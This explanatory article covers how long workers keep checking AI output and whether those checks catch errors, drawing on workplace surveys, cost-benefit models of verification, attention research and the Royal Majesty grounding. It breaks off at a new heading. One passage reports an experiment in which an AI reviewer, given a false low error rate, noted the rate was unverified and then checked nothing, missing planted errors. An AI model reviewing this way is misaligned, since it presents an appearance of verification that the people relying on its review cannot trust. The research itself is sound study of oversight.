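# How long people keep checking AI output at work, and whether the checks still catch errors

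## What counts as checking, and what surveys say about it

People who start using an AI tool in professional work rarely hand the work over all at once. They compare the tool's answers with the files, keep their own spreadsheet, or hold on to the old method in case the tool fails. A verification practice is any habit of this kind, something a person does regularly to find out whether a tool's output is right before relying on it. Not all of these practices last, and people can keep doing a check long after it has stopped catching errors.

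*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary case. Michael, a financial analyst, uploads last quarter's numbers to an AI assistant late on a Friday, skims the summary and sends it to his chief financial officer. At Monday's review, three of the figures do not match the source spreadsheet, which Michael never opened. Skimming was a check of sorts, but it could only show him whether the summary read sensibly, not whether its numbers were right.

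### The practices people keep

Michael could have redone the work by adding up the quarter from the spreadsheet without looking at the summary, then comparing totals. That is slow, but it gives him a second answer that doesn't depend on the tool. Reading through the output is much faster. A careful reader will notice a profit larger than the revenue, but can't tell a plausible wrong number from a right one by reading alone.

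Comparing the output with its source takes less time than redoing the work and also catches errors that look plausible, provided the source is the right version. It can still use up the time saved. In Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026), the reporter describes asking AI to organise data in tables and then having to confirm every cell.

Checking a sample of the items takes less time than checking them all. Suppose Michael's summary held 40 figures, three of them wrong, and he compared ten at random with the spreadsheet. The chance that all ten would be correct is (30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38), or about 41%. Samples of that size, taken over many summaries, give a fair idea of how error-prone a tool is, but a single sample can easily miss the errors in one summary.

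Other practices run alongside the tool. A parallel record is a second record kept beside the one the system produces, such as an analyst's private ledger. It exposes an error only when somebody compares the two. An informal backup is a manual method or copy that staff keep available although no rule requires it, such as last year's spreadsheet template with its formulas intact. It finds no errors while it goes unused, and its value if the tool fails depends on the staff's unaided performance, meaning how well they do the task without the tool. In a parallel run, people use the old method and the new system for the same work over a planned period and compare the results. A finance department might close its books both ways for two quarters before dropping the old method.

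Staff do some of these checks because a rule requires them, and others because they think the checks are worthwhile. A required check usually leaves a signature or a click, which people can keep supplying after they have stopped reading. A private ledger leaves no such record, so its owner can stop keeping it without a manager ever knowing it existed. Much of the checking in offices is probably voluntary. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed employees in 47 countries and found that only about two in five employees reported that their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, while almost one in five did not know.

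### Performing a check and catching errors

Three questions about a check are easily confused: whether people still do it, whether it is independent of the tool, and whether it catches errors. An independent check draws on evidence or judgement that the tool did not supply. Michael's skim was not independent, because everything he looked at came from the assistant. If he had opened the spreadsheet, his check would have been independent.

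A check can take effort without being independent. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports a survey by the market-research company GWI in which 36% of UK business leaders said they cross-check AI output with a different AI tool. Two-thirds of the leaders surveyed also said they had unknowingly acted on out-of-date data or insights. If both tools work from the same out-of-date file, they will agree and both be wrong. Independent checks can also fail, because an analyst may open the wrong version of the spreadsheet or tire halfway down the column.

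Whether a check catches errors is a question about its catch rate, the share of the tool's actual errors that the person checking finds. An error that passes the check and reaches use is an escaped error. Organisations seldom know either number. What their software usually does record is the approval rate, the share of a tool's outputs or requests that a person accepts, and it is tempting to treat that as a substitute. Take a tool that produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are bad:

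| What the person does | Bad outputs stopped | Good outputs rejected | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 10 | 0 | 99.0% | 100% |
| Finds half the errors | 5 | 0 | 99.5% | 50% |
| Reads nothing, approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects ten good outputs, misses every bad one | 0 | 10 | 99.0% | 0% |

In the table, the approval rates of a perfect checker and a person who reads nothing differ by one percentage point. The worst checker, who approves every bad output and rejects ten good ones, has the same approval rate as the perfect one. In general, if *p* is the share of outputs that are bad, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of good outputs that the person wrongly rejects, the approval rate is 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*. Many combinations of *c* and *f* give the same approval rate, and *p* is usually unknown as well.

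A rise in approvals over time is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the tool has improved or that people are checking less carefully. If bad outputs fall from 10 in 1,000 to 2, a perfect checker's approval rate rises from 99.0% to 99.8%. To measure the catch rate, someone has to know where the errors were, either because they came to light later or because the organisation planted them.

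### When relying on a tool is reasonable

Skipping a check is sometimes reasonable. A check is worth doing when its expected saving is greater than the cost of the time it takes. The expected saving is the chance that the output is wrong, times the check's catch rate, times the damage if the error escapes. Suppose one figure in 100 is wrong and a comparison with the source finds 80% of the wrong ones. For a board paper in which a wrong figure costs £5,000 to put right, each comparison saves £40 on average, which is much more than ten minutes of an analyst's time costs. For an internal note in which a wrong figure costs £20, each comparison saves 16 pence, so the analyst has good reason to rely on the tool without checking.

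Complacency is checking an automated system less than its real error rate and the stakes warrant. People decide how much to check based on the error rate they believe in, which may be wrong if they have never measured it. An analyst can be complacent for a year without harm if the tool happens to be right whenever an error would matter.

Automation bias occurs in particular decisions, when a person follows a tool's wrong advice or misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. Michael followed wrong advice when he passed on three wrong figures. An accountant might miss a duplicate invoice because her software did not flag it, even though she would have spotted it on her own. Complacency makes both errors more likely, but a person can also examine an output carefully and still abandon a correct judgement because the output contradicts it.

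### What workers say they do

Several organisations surveyed workers about checking AI output in 2025 and 2026, and their results seem to conflict. In Workday's *Beyond Productivity*, 77% of daily AI users said they audit AI work at least as rigorously as human work. In Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, 40% of workers said they review AI output every time. Gillespie and Lockey's team at the University of Melbourne found that 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating it. The lowest figure for checking comes from O'Reilly's *Employee AI Use Is Moving Faster Than Training and Governance* (2026), a survey conducted by the polling firm Censuswide. TechRadar's *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* reported its finding that 24% of workers verify an AI answer before proceeding.

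| Survey | Who answered | Sponsor's business | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 3,200 leaders and employees at large firms worldwide, all using or exposed to AI; November 2025 | Enterprise software with AI | 77% of daily users audit AI work at least as rigorously as human work |
| O'Reilly | 2,000 UK workers; results published October 2026 | Training | 24% verify before proceeding |
| Resume Now | 1,012 employed US adults; December 2025 | An AI résumé builder | 40% review every time, 25% most of the time |
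| Gillespie and colleagues | 32,352 employees in 47 countries; November 2024 to January 2025 | Consulting (KPMG, which funded the work jointly with the university) | 66% have relied on output without evaluating it |
| Hinds and colleagues | 6,000 full-time digital workers in the US, UK and Australia; December 2025 to January 2026 | Workplace AI search (Glean) | 6.4 hours a week making AI usable |

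Much of the conflict comes from the wording. Gillespie and colleagues asked how often employees had relied on AI output without evaluating the information. The 66% who said they had consists of 24% who answered "rarely" and 42% who answered somewhere from "sometimes" to "very often". In the same survey, 56% said they verify the accuracy of AI output most of the time or always. The two results are compatible because an employee can usually check AI output but sometimes rely on it unchecked. If the same employees answered both questions, at least 22% of them must be in both groups, since 66 and 56 add up to 122.

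A survey that asks whether people have ever skipped a check will also get a "yes" from nearly everyone who uses AI enough, including careful people. After 200 outputs, someone with a 1% chance of skipping the check on any given output has an 87% chance of having skipped at least one check.

The Melbourne and Resume Now results are close when similar answers are compared. Never having relied on unevaluated output, as 34% of workers reported in the Melbourne survey, is roughly equivalent to reviewing it every time, as 40% did in Resume Now's. The share who check at least most of the time is 56% in the Melbourne survey and 65% in Resume Now's. Within each survey, moving the threshold from "always" to "mostly" therefore raises the result by 22 to 25 points. That is a large part of the 53-point gap between O'Reilly's 24% and Workday's 77%, but the surveys also cover different populations, so the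 threshold's exact share of the gap can't be calculated.

Survey results depend about as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. On the same Melbourne question, 78% of respondents in China said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it (University of Melbourne and KPMG, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI China snapshot*, 2025), compared with 51% in New Zealand (University of Melbourne and KPMG, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI New Zealand snapshot*, 2025).

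It is easy to report the "ever" figure as if it described usual behaviour. Lockey and Gillespie avoided this in their own summary, republished as BOOM's *AI at Work Isn't Always Helpful* (2025), where they wrote that two-thirds "have relied on AI output without evaluating it". *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job don't trust it* (Desmarais, Euronews, 2025) reported that most employees admit they do not fact-check AI results before using them at work. The 56% who usually verify contradict that claim. The Melbourne team's label for the behaviour, "complacent use", also implies more than the question can support, because the question did not cover how reliable the tool was or what was at stake.

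Workday's 77% has a different weakness. In one place, Workday says it is the share of daily users who audit AI work with "the same or more rigor" than human work. In another, it is the share of a segment called Low-Return Optimists who check AI output with more rigour, and only 62% of that segment use AI daily. BetaNews' *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output* repeated the version about daily users. Both versions compare checks on AI work with how carefully the respondent treats human work, so a manager who barely checks a colleague's draft can barely check the AI's draft and still count towards the 77%.

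Resume Now reports that 35% "rarely or only occasionally" review AI output. This figure appears to combine the 18% who usually trust the output as it is with the 17% who review it when something seems off. The 17% do check, but their checking depends on errors looking suspicious. About 59% of the respondents had not used AI tools for work, and Resume Now does not state whether they answered the question about reviewing. If only users answered it, the percentages are based on about 400 people.

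TechRadar reports the O'Reilly survey's 24% without the question that produced it, and the wording could matter. In the GWI survey, 29% of leaders verify "most of the time", 31% occasionally and 36% with another AI tool. These add up to 96%, so it looks as though each leader picked one option. If so, the 29% would leave out a leader who checked every output with a second tool. If O'Reilly's respondents also chose one answer from a list of next steps, the 24% would understate how many of them ever verify. Until O'Reilly's wording is clear, its figure deserves less weight than the Melbourne results.

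### Hours spent, and what they buy

Other surveys measured effort. Of the 6.4 hours a week that Hinds and colleagues report workers spend on "botsitting", only about a third is checking. Workers spend 2.2 hours supervising outputs, 2.3 feeding the tools context, 1.7 debugging and 0.2 on cleanup and switching between tools. Workday's estimate that rework offsets 37% of the time AI saves measures checking of one's own tools even less directly, because respondents estimated the time they spent fixing poor AI output from other people.

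Surveys use "checking" to cover a wide range of activities. Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* describes a study in which 99% of 1,000 business decision-makers spent some time each week checking AI outputs. Their methods ranged from quick sense checks (18%) to redoing some or all of the task by hand (20%), and another 18% ignored the output entirely. ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop* reports on a Datarails survey of 270 chief financial officers, in which finance teams spent 26% of their week checking AI output. These figures don't measure how many errors the checkers found. Neither do admissions of failure, such as the 39% of O'Reilly's respondents who had acted on answers that proved inaccurate or unsuitable, because they include only errors that people missed at first and noticed later.

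The surveys' findings and recommendations fit their sponsors' commercial interests. Workday reported a heavy burden of verification, and its product chief told BetaNews that too many AI tools leave users to sort out trust and accuracy. Datarails, which sells finance software, reported the same burden for finance teams. O'Reilly, which sells training, reported too little verification and recommended training. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* noted that Glean sponsors the Work AI Institute, which published the index by Hinds and colleagues. Glean's platform searches a company's internal information, and the index recommends giving AI tools more of a company's context. These interests help explain which questions the sponsors asked and which answers they put in the headline, but they don't make the numbers false.

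All of these surveys rely on self-reports, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that respondents may under-report careless use even when they answer anonymously. Honest answers can also mislead. Michael, for example, could truthfully have told a pollster that he reviewed the summary before sending it.

The surveys are weakest on how long checking lasts, because each one records a single moment. Repeating a survey with new respondents can still miss people who stop checking. Suppose 60 of 100 AI users check regularly. Two years later, half of those 60 have stopped, but 100 new users have arrived and 90 of them check. The share who check is still 60%, so the repeat survey would show no change. Gillespie and colleagues did compare 17 countries in 2022 and 2024, but with different people each time, and they present the result as a general trend. To show that a practice persists, researchers need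 to follow the same workers, or the records their work leaves, for months or years. Hinds and colleagues plan a longitudinal study of that kind.

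## Why checking declines when a tool is usually right

As a tool improves, the expected benefit of each check shrinks, but the check takes as long as before. Checking a good tool less than a bad one may therefore be a reasonable choice. Experiments on attention suggest another explanation, which is that people stop looking carefully at things that rarely go wrong.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and a missed error takes 600 minutes to fix. If the error rate is *p*, each check saves an average of *p* × 0.8 × 600 = 480*p* minutes. Checking takes as much time as it saves when 480*p* = 5, an error rate of about 1.04%.

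Workers don't know a tool's error rate, so they have to estimate it from the results of their checks. Suppose Michael, the analyst who sent his chief financial officer three wrong figures, gets a new tool and decides to check every output. He starts with a uniform prior, meaning he considers every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After *n* checks without an error, Bayes' rule puts the expected error rate at 1/(*n* + 2). That is 8.3% after 10 clean checks and 1/96, exactly the break-even rate, after 94. After the 95th, the expected rate is just below the level at which another check is worthwhile on average, so he stops, having spent nearly eight hours checking.

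He has probably stopped too early. The formula counts an output as right whenever he finds nothing wrong with it, but his check misses one error in five. With those misses included, the expected error rate is about 1.25/(*n* + 2), and he would stop after 119 checks instead of 95. He may also have found no errors by luck. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, nearly twice the break-even rate, there is still a 22% chance that he would find no errors in 95 checks.

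The rule also leaves out what Michael would learn from a check about later outputs. Suppose the error rate was 0.5% when he stopped checking, and an update raises it to 5%. Over the next 1,000 outputs, checking would take 5,000 minutes and save 24,000. At the old error rate it would have saved only 2,400, so he was right to stop at the time. But Michael can't see the change, because his estimate is based on checks he made before the update. He will find out only when escaped errors come back to him, and they may go to somebody else instead. By then he may also be out of practice at checking. Occasional checks would give him some information, but slowly. If he checked one output in 20, he would find his first error after about 500 outputs on average.

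### Choosing how long to check

Michael can also choose how fast to read, but the break-even rule covers only whether he checks at all. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses mathematics from naval search theory to model how long a worker should spend checking. In this model, if a draft contains an error, the time needed to find it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *k* minutes. The chance of finding it within *V* minutes is then 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*), so an error is most likely to be found in the first minutes of checking.

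An error the worker finds takes *R* minutes to repair, and one the worker misses uses up *L* minutes, which may be someone else's. Lijo also assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repaired drafts are sound, and that the worker decides in advance how long to check, aiming to keep the total of all these minutes as low as possible.

After *V* minutes of checking, the chance that the draft contains an error the worker has not found is *p*e^(−*V*/*k*). The chance of finding it in another minute is roughly 1/*k* of that, and finding it saves *L* − *R* minutes. The worker should therefore continue until the chance of an unfound error has fallen to *p*\* = *k*/(*L* − *R*), which takes *V* = *k* ln(*p*/*p*\*) minutes. If *p* is below *p*\*, checking isn't worth starting.

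In Lijo's example, *k* is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *L* is 600, so *p*\* is about 0.85%. The formulas then give these results for tools of different quality:

| Tool's error rate | Minutes of checking per draft | Catch rate | Errors escaping per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 96% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 8.5 |
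| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 5.0 |

Each time the tool's error rate halves, the worker spends 3.5 fewer minutes checking, until checking stops altogether. While the worker still checks, escaped errors stay at 8.5 per 1,000, because the worker always stops at the same remaining risk. A better tool starts closer to that risk, so it saves checking time, but finished work becomes more accurate only once the tool is good enough to use unchecked. Meanwhile, the catch rate falls from 96% to zero, even though this worker knows the error rate and makes no mistakes. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't by itself show that people have become careless.

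Workers decide how long to check based on the error rate they believe a tool has, so those who trust it too much check too little. Suppose the true rate is 10% and a worker believes it is 1%. The worker spends 0.8 minutes checking each draft instead of 12.3, and ten times as many errors escape. This saves about 12 minutes per draft, including time no longer spent on repairs, but the extra escaped errors lead to a loss of about 46 minutes, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A manager who records only the time spent on drafts will see an improvement. A worker who instead believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is loses only about 7 minutes.

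Under other assumptions about how quickly people find errors, the logarithmic rule fails and the escape rate does not stay constant, but over-trust still never makes the work both faster and better. If the worker stops checking after finding one error, slightly more errors escape with a better tool. Errors escape in 0.84% of drafts when the tool's error rate is 2%, compared with 0.60% when it is 30%.

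Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5) rather than on people. The reviewer checked short financial briefs containing planted wrong figures, with instructions to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. In one test the true error rate was 30%. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs. When they gave the true rate, it always looked something up and missed no errors. Warning the reviewer to treat the 3% rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it wrote that the rate was unverified and then looked nothing up.

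Those results support the prediction about over-trust but not the gradual decline in the table. In a separate test whose instructions gave the true error rates, 96% of reviews checked either every line or none. An analyst's instructions don't usually state the penalty for a mistake, so human checkers could behave quite differently.

Lijo cites an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. Over-trust would produce this pattern, but Lijo points out that consultants who judged the tool accurately might also have checked little if a wrong answer in an experiment had little consequence for them.

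### Handing the work over

Many workers can still do the job by hand, which affects whether they check the AI's output. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do the task manually, let the AI do it and check the result (verified delegation), or let the AI do it without a check (pure delegation). The worker weighs the benefit of success and the penalty for failure against the effort. The employer usually has more at stake in the result and bears only part of the effort.

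For a given amount of checking, a worker's expected payoff rises or falls at a constant rate as they delegate more work. The best choice is therefore to delegate everything or nothing, and a small change in the tool can make a worker switch from one to the other.

This can go wrong with the values Huang and colleagues use in their illustrations. A worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, while failure is worth −6 and −12. The employer's payoff also falls by 30% of the worker's effort. If doing the task by hand takes 1 unit of effort, it is worth 3.5 to the worker, compared with 3.1 for pure delegation. A worker who is poor at finding AI errors gains little from checking, and so does the task by hand.

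When the AI improves to 70%, the worker hands over the task without checking the result, for a payoff of 3.8. The employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2 because the AI is still less reliable than the worker it replaced. Even with an accurate view of the AI, the worker makes this choice because they save all of the effort and bear only part of the loss from the extra failures. If the worker also overestimates the AI, the problem gets worse. A modest improvement in checking ability can also hurt, because it can lead someone to give up manual work before they can catch enough of the AI's errors.

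The sudden switches depend on the model's assumption of a straight-line relationship. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises faster as more work is delegated, some workers delegate only part of the work and the change is more gradual. The model also covers a single task, so it predicts a decline in checking over months only if the tool, the worker or the worker's beliefs change in that time.

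Huang and colleagues use one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases to show how to fit the model to data. The clinician was fully correct in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's output, and took about a third less time with it. The AI alone was correct in 14. Fitting the model to these results gives a catch rate of about 9%, but that estimate comes from a one-case difference between the AI alone and the clinician with the AI.

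### What happens to attention

In both models, people choose to check less. In laboratory experiments, people also miss failures while they are supposed to be watching for them. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant, at a high or low level, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with alternating automation.

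The study compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability changed, so it doesn't show that better automation by itself makes people worse at monitoring. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This fits fairly well with the argument that people check less when checking takes attention from other work. Someone who is also steering an aircraft has to take attention from the steering to look at a gauge, while someone with nothing else to do gives up little by watching it.

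Other findings fit less well with the idea that people check only when it seems worth the effort. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention, which fits this idea. But it also finds that experts are complacent as well as novices, that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. If people were only weighing the effort of checking against its benefit, telling them about a tool's failures should change what they do.

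People may check a tool more carefully after experiencing its failures than after only hearing about them, but the benefit can be limited to the kind of failure they experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced the aid missing a fault, while others were only told that it could fail. The first group later relied less on the alarms and overlooked fewer faults. But they were just as complacent about the aid's diagnoses and followed wrong ones as often as the second group did.

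Researchers can measure complacency towards a diagnosis directly. They identify the readings needed to confirm it, then count how many a person opens before accepting it. The office equivalent would be the number of source cells Michael opened before he sent the summary. This measures how much he looked, but not whether he would have noticed a wrong number in front of him.

Errors may also get harder to notice as they become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people searching images miss a target more often when targets seldom appear. If this holds for AI errors, reviewers will catch a smaller share of them as the tool improves. If Michael's catch rate fell from 80% to 50%, his break-even error rate would rise from 1.04% to 1.67%, and he would have reason to stop checking even sooner. The effect could be weaker for him, because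 comparing figures line by line is a different task from searching an image. Lijo's experiment can't show whether rarity lowers the catch rate, because among the drafts for which the reviewer knew the true error rate, only one at the two lowest rates contained an error.

### Studies of people using chatbots

If checking declines as people get used to a tool, studies that cover several months should show it. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and academic staff at a German institute of technology in three waves over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Daily AI use rose from 52.4% in the first wave to 95.7% in the third. The share who described their method as thinking, searching the internet, asking ChatGPT and then further processing the answer rose from 14.3% to 39.1%.

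*On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025), the same team's paper on the third wave, presents such sequences as evidence that people keep checking. It reports that participants tended to take answers to simple problems directly and to use several sources and more processing for complex ones. This would follow from the cost argument if errors are more common in complex work. The paper also mentions participants who had got into the habit of checking too little.

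This is weak evidence that checking lasts. The rise from 14.3% to 39.1% is from 3 people to 9, and the 9 may not include the original 3, because participants left and joined between waves. Participants reported their own methods in a questionnaire, and "further processing" could equally mean editing an answer or checking it.

The team also set four mathematical problems and reported that accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest to 47.8% on the hardest. The percentages for the three easier problems are consistent with a group of 21 people and the percentage for the hardest with a group of 23, so part of the fall may come from comparing different groups. The largest gap between how often participants believed an answer was right and how often it was right also differs between the two papers, at 34.6 percentage points in one and 80.8 in the other. Hümmer and colleagues call the findings exploratory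 and warn against applying them to clinical, legal or corporate work.

In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) questions whether trust lowers checking at all. In a survey of 153 people, mostly students and frequent chatbot users, 67.3% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it. Respondents' answers were essentially uncorrelated with how much they said they trusted the chatbot (*r* = 0.01, 95% CI −0.15 to 0.17). On this evidence, double-checking could be a routine that people follow whether or not they are suspicious.

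The result is less firm than it looks, partly because five respondents gave the same answer to every question, which pushes any correlation upwards. Without them, the correlation was −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. That is still compatible with either no relationship or a modest tendency for people who trust more to check less. Pyae also measured trust and checking with one question each, and the random noise in single questions makes real relationships look weaker.

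Pyae also compared different people at one point in time, whereas the argument about the effort of checking concerns one person whose estimate of a tool changes. People who use a chatbot for important work might trust it more than others do and still check more because their mistakes would be more serious. This could hide any tendency for trust to reduce checking. 68.0% said they always verify facts and only 36.6% said they always verify creative ideas, which is some sign that people check selectively.

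### Negligence or sensible economy

Some researchers object to the word "complacency". *Complacency*, an article on the site of the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's argument from 2000 that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". A missed signal doesn't prove that someone was watching too little, because even an operator who looks at a gauge at the best possible intervals will miss a fault that comes and goes between two looks.

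An investigator needs a standard for how much checking would have been right before calling someone complacent. *A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* calculates such a standard for a flight simulation with one automated task, by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. Applied to earlier experimental data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently overall, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

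Logs of where people looked could count as negligence or good sense, depending on the model used to judge them. In the sampling model, the best monitoring strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, so looking less often at a good system is a mistake, whereas in Lijo's model it is the right thing to do.

A better study would first measure the tool's actual error rate and ask each worker to estimate it. If workers believe that 1% of outputs are wrong when 10% are, they are checking too little by their own reasoning, and showing them the actual rate should bring the checking back. If it doesn't, a mistaken belief was not the main cause of the decline.

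Researchers could also vary the stakes. A worker who is deliberately saving effort will check a board paper more closely than an internal note, even after a long series of outputs without errors. If checking falls equally for both, habit or fatigue is a better explanation.

Planting errors in the output would help show whether people chose to check less or looked and failed to notice. People who miss an error because they never opened the source have cut their effort, and the remaining question is whether that was reasonable. But if they open the right line of the spreadsheet and still approve the wrong figure, saving time can't explain the miss.

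Studies need to measure separately whether checking is worthwhile for the worker and for the employer. Huang's team shows that skipping a check can be sensible for one and damaging for the other, which a study that combined the two would miss. If workers stop checking when it is no longer worth the effort for them personally, the employer may still lose by it. Reminding them to be careful would then do little, because checking would still not be worth their effort.

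## Ships and aircraft: manual backups over several decades

AI tools are too new to show what happens to a manual backup over 20 or 30 years. Ships and airliners have a record that long because their crews used automatic steering and navigation well before today's AI. The satellite receivers, autopilots and flight computers described here are not AI. They follow fixed instructions and fail differently from a language model. But their users have the same problem as Michael, the analyst with the AI summary. The system is nearly always right, and they have to decide how much of the old method to keep up in case it isn't.

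### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The following night it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

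The ship took its position from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came apart at the connector. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which means estimating a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. These estimates made no allowance for wind or current, and an east-northeasterly wind was slowly pushing the ship off to the west. The satellite signal returned for less than three minutes and then disappeared for good at about 13:12. From then until the grounding at 22:25 the next day, the ship sailed on estimated positions for about 33 hours. (The NTSB's figure of more than 34 hours matches the time since departure.)

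The receiver chirped for one second and showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The installer had not connected the receiver's external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark.

Meanwhile, the officers kept plotting the ship's position on the paper chart. The captain required a position every hour, which makes about 33 after the signal was lost. The officers took the latitude and longitude from the GPS receiver. The plotted positions followed the planned route and matched the electronic map on the radar screen, which used the same receiver. When the captain came to the bridge, he looked at both and was satisfied.

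The crew could have checked the GPS against the ship's Loran-C receiver the whole time. The receiver finds a position from land-based radio stations, so it was independent of the GPS, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned. The ship drifted 17 miles off course in 33 hours. At a steady rate, the GPS and Loran-C positions would have been 2 miles apart after four hours and 12 miles apart after a day. The navigator expected the two to agree within a mile near Bermuda and within about 500 metres near the US coast.

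The second officer testified that he did not use Loran-C to verify the GPS, because he regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed. A backup can't reveal a silent failure if the crew uses it only after learning some other way that the main system is wrong. The chief officer said he did compare the two at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day, and found the Loran-C position about a mile southeast of the GPS position. This is hard to reconcile with the ship's real position. By 19:20 the ship was probably passing a buoy 15 miles west-southwest of the one he thought it was, so the Loran-C position should have been many miles west of the GPS position. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking.

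Before satellite navigation, an officer had to observe something to plot a position, such as the bearing of a lighthouse or the height of a star, so plotting was a check on where the ship was. With GPS, officers kept marking the chart every hour, but they took the position from the GPS instead of observing it themselves. The plot could still show an autopilot straying from the route if the GPS was right, but it could not reveal errors in the GPS itself, however carefully the officers plotted.

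### How other checks lost their independence

As a check, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed almost exactly and the alarm did not sound.

The officers had good reason to expect an alarm. In earlier GPS failures, which they called "chopping", the radar map jumped about and the position alarm usually sounded. They had often seen the system fail, but only in ways that were easy to notice. Similarly, in Bahner and colleagues' simulated industrial process, experiencing one kind of failure did not protect people against another. The NTSB also suggests that after years of reliable GPS, the officers may have thought they did not need a second position source.

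The master did seek evidence independent of the GPS by repeatedly asking whether his officers had seen the buoys that mark the shipping lane into Boston. But the chief officer identified the first buoy from a radar target that appeared roughly where the GPS led him to expect one, and glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Both officers therefore relied at least partly on the GPS for answers that should have been a check on it.

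Lookouts had reported high red lights to port before he gave that answer, and blue and white water ahead after it. The second officer took no action either time. The depth alarm would also have warned him, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, if it had been set to the usual three metres, but it was still on its harbour setting of zero.

The ship's speed records also conflicted. An automatic logger on the bridge, which took its data from the GPS receiver, recorded 12.7 knots at every entry after the final loss of signal. The officers' log showed an average of about 19 knots over the first 22 hours of the same period. Anyone who compared the two would have seen that something was wrong, but nobody compared them until after the accident.

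The NTSB's probable cause includes the officers' overreliance on the automation and the second officer's inaction, but also poor training by the cruise line and poor design of the bridge. The officer at the console could not see the GPS and Loran-C receivers. The NTSB recommended that bridge systems take positions from several independent receivers and warn the crew when those positions differ. Such a system would compare the positions on every voyage, even if the officers had stopped doing so themselves.

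An accident report can show in detail how checks failed on one voyage, but not how often they fail. When crews on other ships noticed a discrepancy and corrected their course, there was no accident to report on.

### Paper charts as a backup

International rules now let ships give up paper charts. Since 2002, the SOLAS convention, the main treaty on safety at sea, has allowed an approved electronic chart display (ECDIS) to serve as a ship's charts if the ship has an adequate backup. The backup can be an up-to-date set of paper charts or a suitable second ECDIS, so a ship with two approved systems can sail without paper charts if the country where it is registered accepts the arrangement. Between 2012 and 2018, the treaty made ECDIS compulsory in stages for most large ships on international voyages.

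A second chart helps when the first display breaks down, but two electronic displays that take their position from one faulty receiver will both be wrong in the same way, and so will a pencil mark copied from either. A second chart would not have helped the Royal Majesty, whose officers already had a working paper chart and marked it every hour.

A chart's usefulness as a check depends on the source of the position plotted on it, and an officer can plot a radar range or a visual bearing on either paper or a screen. Paper also needs no electricity, but it helps in a power failure only if the crew can still fix a position by hand, and carrying paper charts doesn't give them practice at that.

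### Which flying skills fade

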